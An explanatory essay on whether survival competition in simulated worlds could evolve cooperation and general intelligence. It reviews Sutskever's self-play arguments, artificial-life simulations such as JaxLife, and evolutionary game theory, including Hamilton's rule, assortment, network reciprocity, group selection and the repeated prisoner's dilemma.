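# Could survival competition in simulated worlds produce cooperation and general intelligence without human-designed shortcuts?

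## What is the claim, and what counts as a shortcut?

Natural selection requires replication (things make copies of themselves), variation (the copying occasionally introduces errors) and selection (some variants leave more copies than others because of the effects of those errors). None of these requires cells or DNA. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) point out in *Digital Genesis* that Darwin's reasoning seems to apply to any system with these features, and they trace attempts to evolve things inside computers back to the earliest digital machines.

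This history led to a proposal about artificial intelligence. A designer fills a simulated world with self-replicators, meaning programs or agents that bring about copies of themselves with occasional errors, and lets the simulation run. Food, energy or space is scarce, so there is a survival competition, in which agents persist and multiply only by obtaining what they need in a world shared with rivals. In its strongest form, the proposal is that the population will produce agents that cooperate, and eventually agents with general intelligence, without anyone specifying either trait in advance. General intelligence here means the ability to reach goals in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, including ones the agents never met in training.

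### The argument in five premises

1. Selection acting on self-replicators produced human intelligence.
2. A computer can simulate that process, or enough of it.
3. Rivals adapt to one another, so the problems facing each agent keep getting harder and ability keeps rising.
4. Over long horizons cooperation pays, so selection produces cooperation too.
5. Researchers therefore need to design very little.

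Premise 1 is ordinary biology. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), a recent statement of the argument, stresses that evolution produced a brain of roughly 86 billion neurons without an objective function (a formula that scores how well a system is doing), a reward model or a training pipeline. It also draws on Richard Dawkins's "universal Darwinism", the idea that Darwinian selection will appear wherever the conditions for it exist, whether in chemistry or in software. This implies that selection can occur in a computer, but not that it will produce minds there, since most lineages on Earth have reproduced for a very long time without evolving a brain.

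*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents a better-known argument that starts from the same fact: evolution produced human intelligence, so purposeful engineering should get similar results more efficiently. That argument relies on engineers' foresight to beat evolution, whereas under the survival argument engineers would leave the work to competition. For both arguments, it is hard to judge from our own case how likely intelligence was to evolve, because only planets where it did evolve have anyone to ask the question.

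*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) grants that a full-fidelity physics simulation of Earth, run for billions of years, could produce beings as capable as humans, but calls it clearly infeasible. A feasible simulation has to leave things out, so anyone acting on premise 2 has to guess which details of the world are needed to produce such beings. The paper's guess is that low-level control, perception and evolving bodies may be dispensable, and that the accumulation of culture across generations may matter more.

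In Premise 3, competition drives progress by creating new challenges. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes how this happens in nature, where a fitter strategy changes the environment for everyone else and so sets them new problems. Researchers call the resulting sequence of problems an autocurriculum. For the premise to hold, such sequences must not only occur but also continue, and they must keep rewarding broader ability rather than, say, a cycle of narrow tricks in which each beats the last and loses to the next.

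The conclusion has practical appeal. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall (2021) complains about the manual effort that goes into rewards, architectures and learning algorithms, and suggests that an algorithm could discover these itself. He asks whether reproduction alone, in the context of survival, could produce intelligence in machines.

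### Fitness, reward and self-play

Several different processes go by the name of competition here, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

In a conventional evolutionary algorithm, the researcher writes a fitness function that scores each candidate, and the program copies those that score well. If the researcher wants strings of ones, the function counts the ones in each string. Fitness is endogenous when reproductive success depends on what happens in the simulated world rather than on a score. An agent that finds food has the energy to copy itself, and an agent that fails to find it dies. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes simulations of this type, in which agents had to gather resources to survive and reproduce. In large worlds, agents with a compass-like sense reliably evolved to make long trips from the ocean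 onto land and back, without supervision.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, uses "domestication" to mean selection by people who choose traits they like, such as docility. Such selection may still satisfy a minimal definition of natural selection, but the traits it favours depend on the breeder.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward it can expect. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, summarised the method in a talk transcribed by Hart (2018), *Ilya Sutskever’s Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*, as trying something random and doing it again if it goes better than expected. Reward changes an agent during its own life, whereas fitness is a measure of how many descendants it leaves. Maximising reward does not necessarily maximise fitness, which is why *Mimicking Evolution with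 Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had to construct a special reward function to make an agent that did the first also do the second.

An agent also has to receive reward often enough to learn from it. If the reward comes only at some distant final state, a beginner never gets any and never improves, so designers commonly "shape" the reward by also rewarding small steps along the way. Survival alone provides no such intermediate rewards. An agent can't learn from its own death, which changes only the make-up of the population.

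In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its opponent is always about as good as it is, so it wins roughly half the time and the task stays suitably difficult. Sutskever's *Meta Learning and Self Play*, the abstract for a talk in Toronto, lists the attractions as a finely graded curriculum, a potentially indefinite incentive to improve, and a way of converting computing power into data. But agents in ordinary self-play don't starve or reproduce. A reward for winning and a hand-written learning algorithm replace the deaths and births that drive natural selection.

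### Sutskever's version of the idea

The most prominent statement of the argument is in an update that Sutskever sent to Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, his fellow OpenAI co-founders, on 12 June 2017. It stayed private until OpenAI (2024) published it during the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. In a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), Sutskever wrote that agents put into an environment together, however clever or stupid, will face exactly the level of challenge that only outsmarting the competition can meet. He compared them to a group of children, who find each other's company challenging, and thought the same would be true of a collection of superintelligences. He concluded that the "solution" to self-play is to become more intelligent without bound. He also argued that self-play yields "something out of nothing", because simple rules can have immensely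 complex best strategies.

A month later, on 12 July, he gave a more specific timeline. He expected that within as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to give a real chance of AGI, provided researchers had the right algorithm. He expected them to find that algorithm within two to four further years of experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation". The following January, in an email collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman also called self-play in a competitive multi-agent environment a credible path, and cited the Go program AlphaGo and OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 as validation.

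Sutskever supported the idea with an argument from human evolution. The programme of NeurIPS's *Metalearning Symposium* (2017) lists his talk "Self-Play" on 7 December. According to *An observation on self-play*, an essay that quotes from his talk at that conference, he proposed that hominids reached a point where the threat to survival was "less the lion and more the other humans". In this account, once rivals within the tribe have large brains, a slightly larger brain helps an individual gain or keep high status, and the result is an intelligence explosion on a biological timescale.

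He repeated the theory a few months later in a lecture at MIT, *Ilya Sutskever: OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play* (2018). He argued that human brains grew quickly over the past two million years because standing in the tribe had come to matter more than the tiger. As evidence, he noted that social apes and social birds have converged on some similar behaviours, despite having very different brains and a very distant common ancestor. If the self-play programme succeeded, he said, it should produce a society of agents with language, theory of mind (a grasp of what others believe and want), trade, politics and a justice system. If general intelligence emerges in such a society, and if the Dota bot's rapid improvement carries over, the agents' competence should also rise very fast.

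Sutskever presented all of this as speculation. He joked that at least one scientific paper supported the tribe theory, and he called his forecast of rapid progress a digression. The claim depends heavily on its two "ifs". The biggest open question, which he raised himself, is how to get agents to solve useful tasks set from outside after they have learned whatever self-play happens to teach. He discussed self-play again in a 2025 interview with Patel.

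Sutskever's proposal is very different from selection on self-replicators. He used evolution as an analogy, but the mechanism he had in mind was reinforcement learning. When a member of the MIT audience asked about evolutionary methods, he answered that they were not great for training agents with large networks. He also expected people to discover the learning algorithm. Even if every system he cited did what he claimed, the results would bear mostly on premise 3. They would show that rivals can generate a curriculum for an agent that already has a good way to learn, but not whether selection through births and deaths could have produced that way of learning.

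When asked whether agents would need a very accurate model of physics, he said that such a requirement would be a problem, but that he was very certain researchers could avoid it. He compared simulation to school, where a pupil learns to solve problems, negotiate and persist, then enters a world that violates many of the old assumptions and keeps learning there. This comparison supports premise 2 only if the agents also keep learning after they leave the simulation.

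### Cooperation is a separate conclusion

When another questioner at MIT asked about collaboration, Sutskever replied that people cooperate because it is much better for them individually than the alternative, and that in a sufficiently open-ended game cooperation would be "the winning strategy". This is premise 4, and the tribe theory does not establish it. Standing in a tribe is a matter of rank, and a slightly larger brain could help its owner gain rank by deceiving the neighbours as much as by helping them.

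In evolutionary terms, cooperation is behaviour that benefits another agent and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. Defection means taking the benefit of others' cooperation without paying its cost. The standard model of the temptation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Four payoffs define it. The usual illustrative numbers, for the player choosing the row, are these:

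| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward for mutual cooperation) | S = 0 (the "sucker's" payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment for mutual defection) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, because T > R against a cooperator and P > S against a defector. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation gives both players more than taking turns exploiting each other.

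If the payoffs are numbers of offspring, survival competition can eliminate cooperation. In a large population where agents meet at random, a fraction *p* always cooperate and the rest always defect. A cooperator averages 3*p* offspring and a defector averages 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. The defector's lead is *p* + 1, which is positive at every value of *p*. Defectors therefore spread until no cooperators remain, and everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated, averaging 1 offspring instead of 3. For cooperation to survive, Premise 4 needs some further feature of the world, such as repeated meetings between the same agents. In Sutskever's answer, only the phrase "sufficiently open-ended" could cover such a feature.

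Intelligence and cooperation can also each arise without the other. Ants cooperate on a huge scale with tiny brains, and the cells of a body cooperate with no brains at all. Octopuses are largely solitary yet show traits associated with intelligence. Go is a clearer example because one player's win is the other's loss. Players gain nothing by cooperating, so self-play can raise skill indefinitely without producing cooperation. The intelligence conclusion rests on premises 1 to 3 and the cooperation conclusion mainly on premise 4, so a simulation could support either conclusion without supporting the other.

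### Five kinds of shortcut

The claim that "little need be designed" is hard to test without a definition of design. A shortcut is anything the designers supply that selection would otherwise have had to find. Most shortcuts fall into five kinds.

| Kind of shortcut | What designers may supply | What evolution on Earth had |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the world | Physics, sources of energy, a list of possible actions | Physics and chemistry |
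| Machinery of reproduction | A ready-made copying operation, a mutation rate, restarts after extinction | Chemistry that first had to become self-copying |
| Architecture and learning algorithm | A neural network, memory, senses, a rule for changing with experience | Nervous systems and learning that selection built |
| Rewards and curricula | Points for winning or helping, tasks in order of difficulty | Hunger, pain and curiosity that selection built; rivals and a changing climate |
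| Human data | Text, recorded games, demonstrations | No counterpart until organisms made a culture of their own |

JaxLife avoids some of these shortcuts and relies heavily on others. Its agents live on a grid whose cells slowly regain energy, and they die if they run out, so fitness is determined within the simulation. The system uses no reward score or human data. But Lu and colleagues wrote a "reproduce" action that lets an agent with enough energy copy its network with small random changes, and the program restarts from random networks if all the agents die. They also chose the network's design, including its memory, and stocked the world with programmable robots. They gave the agents a channel for sending messages, so when agents begin to respond to messages, they have evolved a use for a channel they were given.

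Human data is the easiest of the five shortcuts to overlook. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), large language models controlled the agents in a survival simulation. The agents received no instructions on how to behave and no examples, but they cooperated, attacked each other and hoarded resources. The paper attributes all of this behavior to what the models had learned beforehand, and likens that learning to genetic memory. The comparison is only partly fair, because the models learned from enormous quantities of human writing. If such agents share food, it may be because humans have written so much about sharing, so the result is weak evidence about whether selection alone would produce it.

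A simulated world may never be entirely free of shortcuts, because someone always writes its rules. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Self-replicating structures can emerge in it, but always "inside a closed specification". Hahm's proposal for evolving whole species of generally intelligent agents, *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species*, also begins with a designer who sets up the simulation by hand. Earth had rules too, but nobody chose them with an outcome in mind or adjusted them after a disappointing run.

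So "no shortcuts" can only be a matter of degree, depending on how much of the answer the supplied parts already contain. *A Self-Replication Basis For Designing Complex Agents* (Karimpanal, 2018) is an extreme case of supplying the answer. Karimpanal objects to fitness functions and replaces them with a "replication rule": agents that satisfy the rule copy themselves, with a 20% chance of mutation, and the rest disappear. In his main test, the agents were lists of whole numbers up to 100, and a list could replicate only if it was an unbroken sequence of primes starting from 2. Without further intervention, the population exploded and the lists grew no longer than five numbers. When the program periodically removed the shorter lists, the full sequence of primes appeared in about a minute on a desktop computer. The method uses no score, and the agents do replicate, but the rule describes the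 solution and removing the shorter lists pushes the population towards it.

Building in a law of gravity would be much less of a shortcut, since gravity fits a world of bacteria as well as a world of engineers. A built-in feature can also undermine one conclusion but not the other. Awarding points for helping a neighbour would undermine a claim that cooperation evolved, while leaving a claim about intelligence largely intact. If agents were instead given a sophisticated learning algorithm, their cooperation could still have come from selection, but much of their intelligence would have come from the people who wrote the algorithm.

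## When does selection favour cooperation?

Cooperation loses in the simplest model of survival competition, and biologists have worked out fairly exactly what has to change before it can win. The calculation is easiest with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator loses *c* offspring to give its partner a larger number, *b*, while a defector loses nothing and gives nothing. If *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and everyone starts with one offspring, the payoffs are R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. These match the earlier table except that T, the temptation to defect, is slightly smaller.

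### Defectors win by default

The replicator equation describes how the shares of competing types change when fitter types leave more offspring. Let *x* be the fraction of cooperators, *f* their average fitness and *g* the average fitness of defectors. The cooperators' share grows in proportion to how far their fitness exceeds the population average, which is *xf* + (1 − *x*)*g*:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*[*f* − *xf* − (1 − *x*)*g*] = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f* − *g*)

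In a well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so any individual's partner is a cooperator with probability *x*. Leaving out the baseline, cooperators average *f* = *bx* − *c* and defectors average *g* = *bx*. The difference is −*c*, so

d*x*/d*t* = −*cx*(1 − *x*)

This is negative whenever both types are present, so defectors take over, as they did with the earlier payoffs. If cooperating lowers fitness per generation by 1%, a population goes from 99% cooperators to 99% defectors in about 920 generations.

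The benefit *b* cancels out of the final equation because defectors receive as much help as cooperators do. For cooperation to spread, something has to direct more of the help to cooperators or penalise defection. Repeated meetings between the same partners can do this, but several other mechanisms work when two individuals meet only once.

### Helping relatives

Relatives are more likely than strangers to carry the same genes, so a gene for helping them may be helping copies of itself. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) introduced inclusive fitness to account for this. An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it would have had without any help or harm from its neighbours, plus its own effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness, *r*. Relatedness is the fraction of genes that two individuals are expected to share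 through common ancestors, which is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the reproduction the recipient gains and *c* is the reproduction the helper gives up.

Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sibling can have three more. The sibling has an even chance of carrying the gene behind this behaviour, so the gene gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for a loss of 1, and it spreads. The same sacrifice gains only 0.75 for a half-sibling and 0.375 for a cousin, so selection acts against it. Selection would favour the sacrifice for a cousin only if the cousin had more than eight extra offspring as a result.

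The replicator equation gives the same answer. When siblings play the game, a cooperator's partner has inherited the same variant with probability ½ and is otherwise drawn at random, so the partner cooperates with probability ½ + ½*x*. A defector's partner cooperates with probability ½*x*. Cooperators therefore average 3(½ + ½*x*) − 1, or 0.5 + 1.5*x*, while defectors average 1.5*x*. Cooperators lead by half an offspring, which equals *rb* − *c*, however rare they are.

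This result assumes that a single *b* and a single *c* can describe the effects of help. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, points out that real cooperation often involves several individuals whose contributions combine in complicated ways. For example, a moderate amount of help might raise fitness while a large amount lowers it. Biologists often deal with this by fitting a straight line to data on help and offspring numbers and using its slope as *b*. The inequality then always agrees with the change observed over one generation, but it doesn't predict that change, because the researchers already knew it when they fitted the line. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, allows for curved relationships by adding further benefit and relatedness terms. Allen considers this a better description, though it doesn't predict the outcome either. When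 effects don't simply add up, comparing *rb* with *c* gives only a first estimate.

### Assortment

Kinship is one source of assortment, the tendency of cooperators to interact with cooperators more often than chance would give. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, argue that assortment is the more fundamental requirement. In their model, individuals form groups of *N*. Each cooperator pays *c* to add *b* to a common pot, and all *N* members share the pot equally. Let a cooperator have on average *e* cooperators among its groupmates, and a defector *d*. Cooperators spread if

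(*e* + 1)*b*/*N* − *c* > *db*/*N*

The extra 1 is the cooperator's own contribution. Rearranging gives Hamilton's rule again, with *r* = (*e* + 1 − *d*)/*N*, but *r* now measures how much more help cooperators receive than defectors, whatever the reason.

If cooperators and defectors never share a group, *r* is 1 and cooperation spreads whenever *b* > *c*. In randomly formed groups, *e* equals *d*, so *r* is 1/*N* and cooperators spread only if each one's share of the benefit from its own contribution exceeds *c*. If every group contains exactly one cooperator, *r* is 0 and cooperators decline however large *b* is.

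Selection can favour cooperation even when the cooperators don't share the genes for it. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine bacteria that can start making a useful enzyme through either of two unrelated genes. If carriers of one gene tend to share groups with carriers of the other, both genes can spread, although neither helps copies of itself.

Assortment can arise in nature in several ways. Animals may recognise their kin, or simply stay near them. Gardner (2010) discusses Richard Dawkins's example of a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help anyone else with a green beard. A mutant with the beard but without the helpfulness would receive help without giving any, so this works only if the signal is hard to separate from the behaviour. A gene could also bring its carriers together without any visible signal, by making them prefer the same habitat.

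### Neighbours on a network

Assortment can arise without recognition if offspring settle near their parents, because cooperators then form clusters. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues worked out when such clusters expand on a network where each individual has *k* neighbours. A cooperator loses *c* for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains *b*. At each step a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to replace it with their own offspring, with chances proportional to their fitness.

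The calculation assumes that the network is large and that the game has only a small effect on fitness. A mutation with no effect on fitness would have a 1/*N* chance of eventually taking over a population of *N* individuals. A single cooperator has a higher chance than this if *b*/*c* > *k*.

The rule follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector competing for the same gap. Because of clustering, the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among its other *k* − 1 neighbours than the defector has. It receives *b* more from them but loses *ck* by helping its own neighbours, so its lead is *b* − *ck*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, cooperation can spread around a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not across a square grid, where everyone has four. When Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated networks of 100 and 500 individuals, the rule fitted the results well, although cooperators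 needed a somewhat larger benefit on irregular networks with many links.

If birth comes before death, selection never favours cooperation, however large *b* is. In this version, the program first chooses an individual to reproduce, with chances proportional to fitness, and the offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The competing cooperator and defector are therefore neighbours. The cooperator still has one extra cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both receive the same amount of help, and only the cooperator gives up fitness to help others. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) found in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that this result holds for every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

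Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, call this sensitivity troubling because modellers impose a strict order of events for convenience, while natural populations don't follow one. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four such procedures and finds that cooperation can succeed when fitness affects the second event, a contest among neighbours, but not when it affects only the first, in which the whole population takes part. So a programmer's rule for placing newborn agents on a grid may determine whether cooperation can evolve there.

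### When relatives are also rivals

Hamilton expected helping to be most common in "viscous" populations, whose members stay near their birthplace and so live among relatives. But these relatives also compete for the same food and space. P. D. Taylor showed in *Altruism in viscous populations* (1992) that this competition can exactly cancel the evolutionary benefit of helping relatives.

His model has many patches, each with *N* breeding females. A helper gives up *c* offspring to produce *b* extra offspring shared among all the females on her patch, including herself. Each young female stays on the patch with probability *s* and otherwise leaves for a distant one, and the young then compete for *N* breeding places. Let *R* be a female's average relatedness to the young born on her patch, counting her own. In the simplest case, asexual reproduction, helping spreads if

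*bR* − *c* − *s*²(*b* − *c*)*R* > 0

The last term accounts for crowding. Helping adds *b* − *c* young to the patch. Each stays with probability *s* and pushes out another individual. That individual was also born there with probability *s*, and if it was, it is related to the helper.

Relatedness depends on *s* too. Two young from the same patch share a mother with probability 1/*N*. If they have different mothers, both mothers were born on that patch with probability *s*², in which case the mothers are related by *R*. This gives *R* = 1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*s*²*R*, and substituting it into the condition for helping gives *b*/*N* > *c*. The same condition applies in randomly formed groups, so viscosity does not change it. With ten females to a patch, *R* is 0.1 if all the young leave and about 0.37 if nine in ten stay, but in both cases *b* has to exceed 10*c*. Taylor obtained the same result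 for sexual reproduction.

In a second paper that year, Taylor (1992) noted that Hamilton had seen part of the problem himself. By 1971, Hamilton was describing models as rather hostile to altruism if they had no long-range movement and no room for thriving areas to expand.

However, Taylor found that selection can favour help among the young just before they leave, because the extra survivors then spread out instead of crowding each other. Whitlock (2011) argues that the exact cancellation needs restrictive conditions. In many natural populations, fewer individuals contribute to the next generation than a headcount would suggest. Altruism can evolve in these populations, and it evolves more easily when movement is limited.

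*Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (Kanwal and Gardner, 2022) drops Taylor's assumption that everyone leaves with the same probability. If individuals can respond to crowding, selection favours leaving when the patch is full. The extra young that altruism produces then move away, so competition between relatives no longer offsets the benefit. With two breeders per patch and four in five migrants dying on the way, the paper's formula shows that selection can favour altruism until the altruist's loss reaches about 63% of the benefit, compared with 50% when dispersal doesn't depend on crowding. Simulations of 50,000 breeders over 20,000 generations showed the same general pattern.

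*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) proposes keeping Hamilton's rule but measuring relatedness against an individual's local competitors rather than the whole population. A brother is worth helping if the individuals he displaces are less closely related to the helper than he is. Staying close to home therefore promotes cooperation only if some of the resulting competition is with outsiders.

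### Selection between groups

A population divided into groups can favour cooperators overall even while defectors beat them inside every group. Suppose one group has 80 cooperators and 20 defectors, and another has the reverse. Help goes to random members of the helper's own group, and *b*, *c* and the baseline are 3, 1 and 1 as before. After one generation the numbers are:

| | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators' share |
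|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 → 192 | 20 → 68 | 80% → 74% |
| Second group | 20 → 12 | 80 → 128 | 20% → 9% |
| Both together | 100 → 204 | 100 → 196 | 50% → 51% |

Cooperators' share fell within each group but rose overall, because the group with more of them grew much faster. This is another case of assortment, since on average 68% of a cooperator's groupmates are cooperators, against 32% of a defector's. So *r* is 0.36 and *rb* is 1.08, just above the cost. Biologists have argued for decades over whether kin selection or group selection explains such cases, but Fletcher and Doebeli think the two are often different ways of describing the same events.

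The gain can't last if the groups stay sealed, because defectors will eventually take over both. Something has to keep renewing the differences between groups. In one standard model, a group splits in two when it reaches *n* members and another group dies out, which keeps the number of groups at *m*. If splits are rare and the game has a small effect on fitness, selection favours cooperation when *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*. Twenty groups of up to 10 members need a ratio above 1.5, while two groups of up to 20 need one above 11.

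### Punishment

Punishment works by lowering defectors' payoffs instead of directing help towards cooperators. Suppose a fraction *y* of the population cooperate and also reduce the payoff of any defector they meet by *F*. A defector loses *yF* on average, so cooperators do better once *yF* is greater than *c*, the payoff they give up by cooperating. If *c* is 1 and *F* is 4, punishers have to make up more than a quarter of the population.

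But punishing usually reduces the punisher's fitness too. Cooperators who leave the punishing to others avoid this loss, so they do better than the punishers as long as there are defectors to punish. Once the defectors are gone, the two kinds of cooperator do equally well, and punishers may become rarer by chance until defection is advantageous again. Punishment also has difficulty getting started, because a lone punisher among defectors loses fitness by punishing them all without deterring any. Punishing is itself a kind of cooperation, and models in which it evolves have typically relied on groups, networks or reputation to support it.

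Coercion may start cooperation that later continues without it. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* models a mother who manipulates her offspring into helping her raise more young. With helpers available, mothers evolve to specialise in reproduction, which increases the benefit of help. Sometimes the benefit grows enough that helping becomes the better option for the offspring too, and the conflict ends.

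### How cooperation built larger organisms

The best evidence that selection can produce lasting cooperation is the structure of living things. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of "major transitions" in evolution. In several of these, independent units combined into a larger one. *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* gives as examples genes joining into genomes, genomes into complex cells, cells into bodies, and organisms into societies. In each case the parts could gain by reproducing at the expense of the whole, as cancer cells do. The larger unit lasts only if something limits their opportunity or incentive to do so.

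| Larger unit | Parts | What limits cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Genes | The cell copies its genes together, and each usually has an even chance of entering an egg or sperm |
| Complex cell | A host cell and the bacteria that became its mitochondria | Mitochondria can't reproduce outside the cell, and usually only the mother passes them on |
| Animal body | Cells | The body grows from a single cell, so its cells are nearly identical genetically |
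| Insect colony with sterile workers | Insects | The colony's founder originally mated with one male for life; in some species workers destroy each other's eggs |

Growing from a single cell removes most of the conflict between an animal's cells at the start. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the egg or sperm cells it supports carry the same genes. Insect siblings, by contrast, are not clones. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that colonies with fully sterile workers evolved only where a single female founded the colony after mating with a single male. A worker in such a colony is as closely related to her siblings, on average, as she would be to her own offspring (*r* = 0.5), so she gains genetically by giving up reproduction if she can raise even slightly more siblings than offspring. If her mother had mated equally with two males, her average relatedness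 to siblings would be 0.375, and she would have to raise more than four siblings for every three offspring she gave up.

Biologists disagree about how much the suppression of conflict mattered in these transitions, and some recent work gives it a minor role. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts that bodies made of clones probably began without conflict, but argues that insect colonies did not, since their members had opposing interests over matters such as who should replace the founding queen. He also argues that conflict remained important after each transition because it could hold back the new unit's further development. The partners that formed the complex cell were unrelated, so kinship could not have aligned their interests. Their reproduction had to become tied together instead.

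### What a simulated world would need

None of these routes requires a designer to reward helping, but each requires a particular kind of world. Before anyone can expect cooperation to evolve in a simulation, it should have the following features:

- Agents can do things that cost them less than they benefit someone else.
- Agents inherit differences in how much they help, and the help affects reproduction. The simulation runs for enough generations, with a large enough population, for small differences in fitness to outweigh chance.
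- Help reaches other cooperators more often than chance would give, through kin recognition, offspring that settle nearby, lasting groups or signals that are hard to fake. Repeated meetings or reputation can serve instead.
- Agents that receive help have room to multiply without mainly displacing the helper's own relatives. They might move away from crowded areas or expand into empty ones.
- On a fixed network, each agent has few neighbours compared with the ratio of benefit to cost, and the rules for birth and death don't cancel the advantage of clustering.
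- If cooperation is to come from competition between groups, the groups are numerous and small, differ from one another, and can split or die out.
- If it is to come from punishment, agents can identify and harm defectors cheaply, and something repays those who do the punishing.
- If agents are to merge into larger units, the parts reproduce mainly through the whole, for example by starting each new unit from a single member.

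## Why do long-term benefits matter, and when does selection ignore them?

A long horizon can favour cooperation in several ways. Two agents may meet repeatedly and respond to each other's past behaviour. An agent may give something up now for a much later benefit, such as a store of food. Or many agents may depend on a resource, such as a fishery, that lasts only if they all limit their use of it. Premise 4, which holds that cooperation is beneficial over long horizons and that selection therefore produces it, does not distinguish these cases. Each requires different conditions, and those for the shared resource are the hardest to meet.

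### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round they play another with probability δ. This probability, called the shadow of the future, determines how much later rounds count toward the payoff of an action now. At δ = 0 they never meet again, and at δ = 0.9 they play ten rounds on average.

A strategy called grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for ever. An agent facing such a partner can cooperate throughout and earn

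R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

or it can defect, which brings T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so cooperation can hold between partners who play only two rounds on average.

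Tit-for-tat is more lenient. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, so a partner that has defected can win back its cooperation by cooperating once. This means a partner can also exploit it by defecting every other round, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That pattern is worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), and steady cooperation is worth at least as much if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with the same payoffs.

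In the version of the game where a cooperator loses *c* to give its partner *b*, both thresholds equal *c*/*b*. The condition is then δ*b* ≥ *c*, which has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of another meeting, δ, in place of relatedness.

All this assumes that the players can't tell which round will be the last. If they can, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, because no one can reward them for it later. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore won't change what happens in the last, so they have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

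### Tit-for-tat's success

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play the repeated game against each other. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament. Another tournament followed with 62 programs, and its entrants knew the results of the first. Tit-for-tat won both. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists four properties Axelrod identified in successful strategies: they never defected first, they retaliated, they forgave, and other players could easily understand them. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its partner in any match, but it won on total points because so many of its matches settled into mutual cooperation.

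Axelrod also treated the second tournament's entries as a population in which high-scoring programs became more common. Some programs spread at first by exploiting weak opponents, then declined once those opponents had died out, while tit-for-tat kept spreading.

Axelrod and Hamilton applied the result to biology in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). They showed that a population of tit-for-tat players can resist any invading strategy if δ is above both thresholds. They also argued that reciprocity doesn't require a brain, because a bacterium can respond to what its neighbours do, and an organism that stays with one partner doesn't need to recognise it.

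### What repetition doesn't guarantee

Constant defection is stable too. At δ = 0.9, two defectors earn 10 each over a match of repeated rounds. A lone tit-for-tat player among them earns only 9, because it loses the first round of every match. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, so the strategy can spread if its players meet each other in more than one match in 21. Even with repeated rounds, then, some form of assortment must first bring them together.

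The folk theorem makes the outcome even harder to predict, because it shows that patience makes many arrangements possible besides cooperation. If the players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs can result from an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The game must be able to produce those payoffs, and each player must get more than it could secure against a hostile partner, which in this game is 1. For example, one player might defect every second round while the other always cooperates. They would average 4 and 1.5 respectively, and the second player would accept this if the alternative were mutual defection.

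Mistakes also disrupt cooperation between tit-for-tat players. If one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until another mistake occurs. That mistake is as likely to lock them into mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If mistakes are rare and the match is long enough, each player averages 2.25 points per round, no better than if both had chosen their moves by tossing coins.

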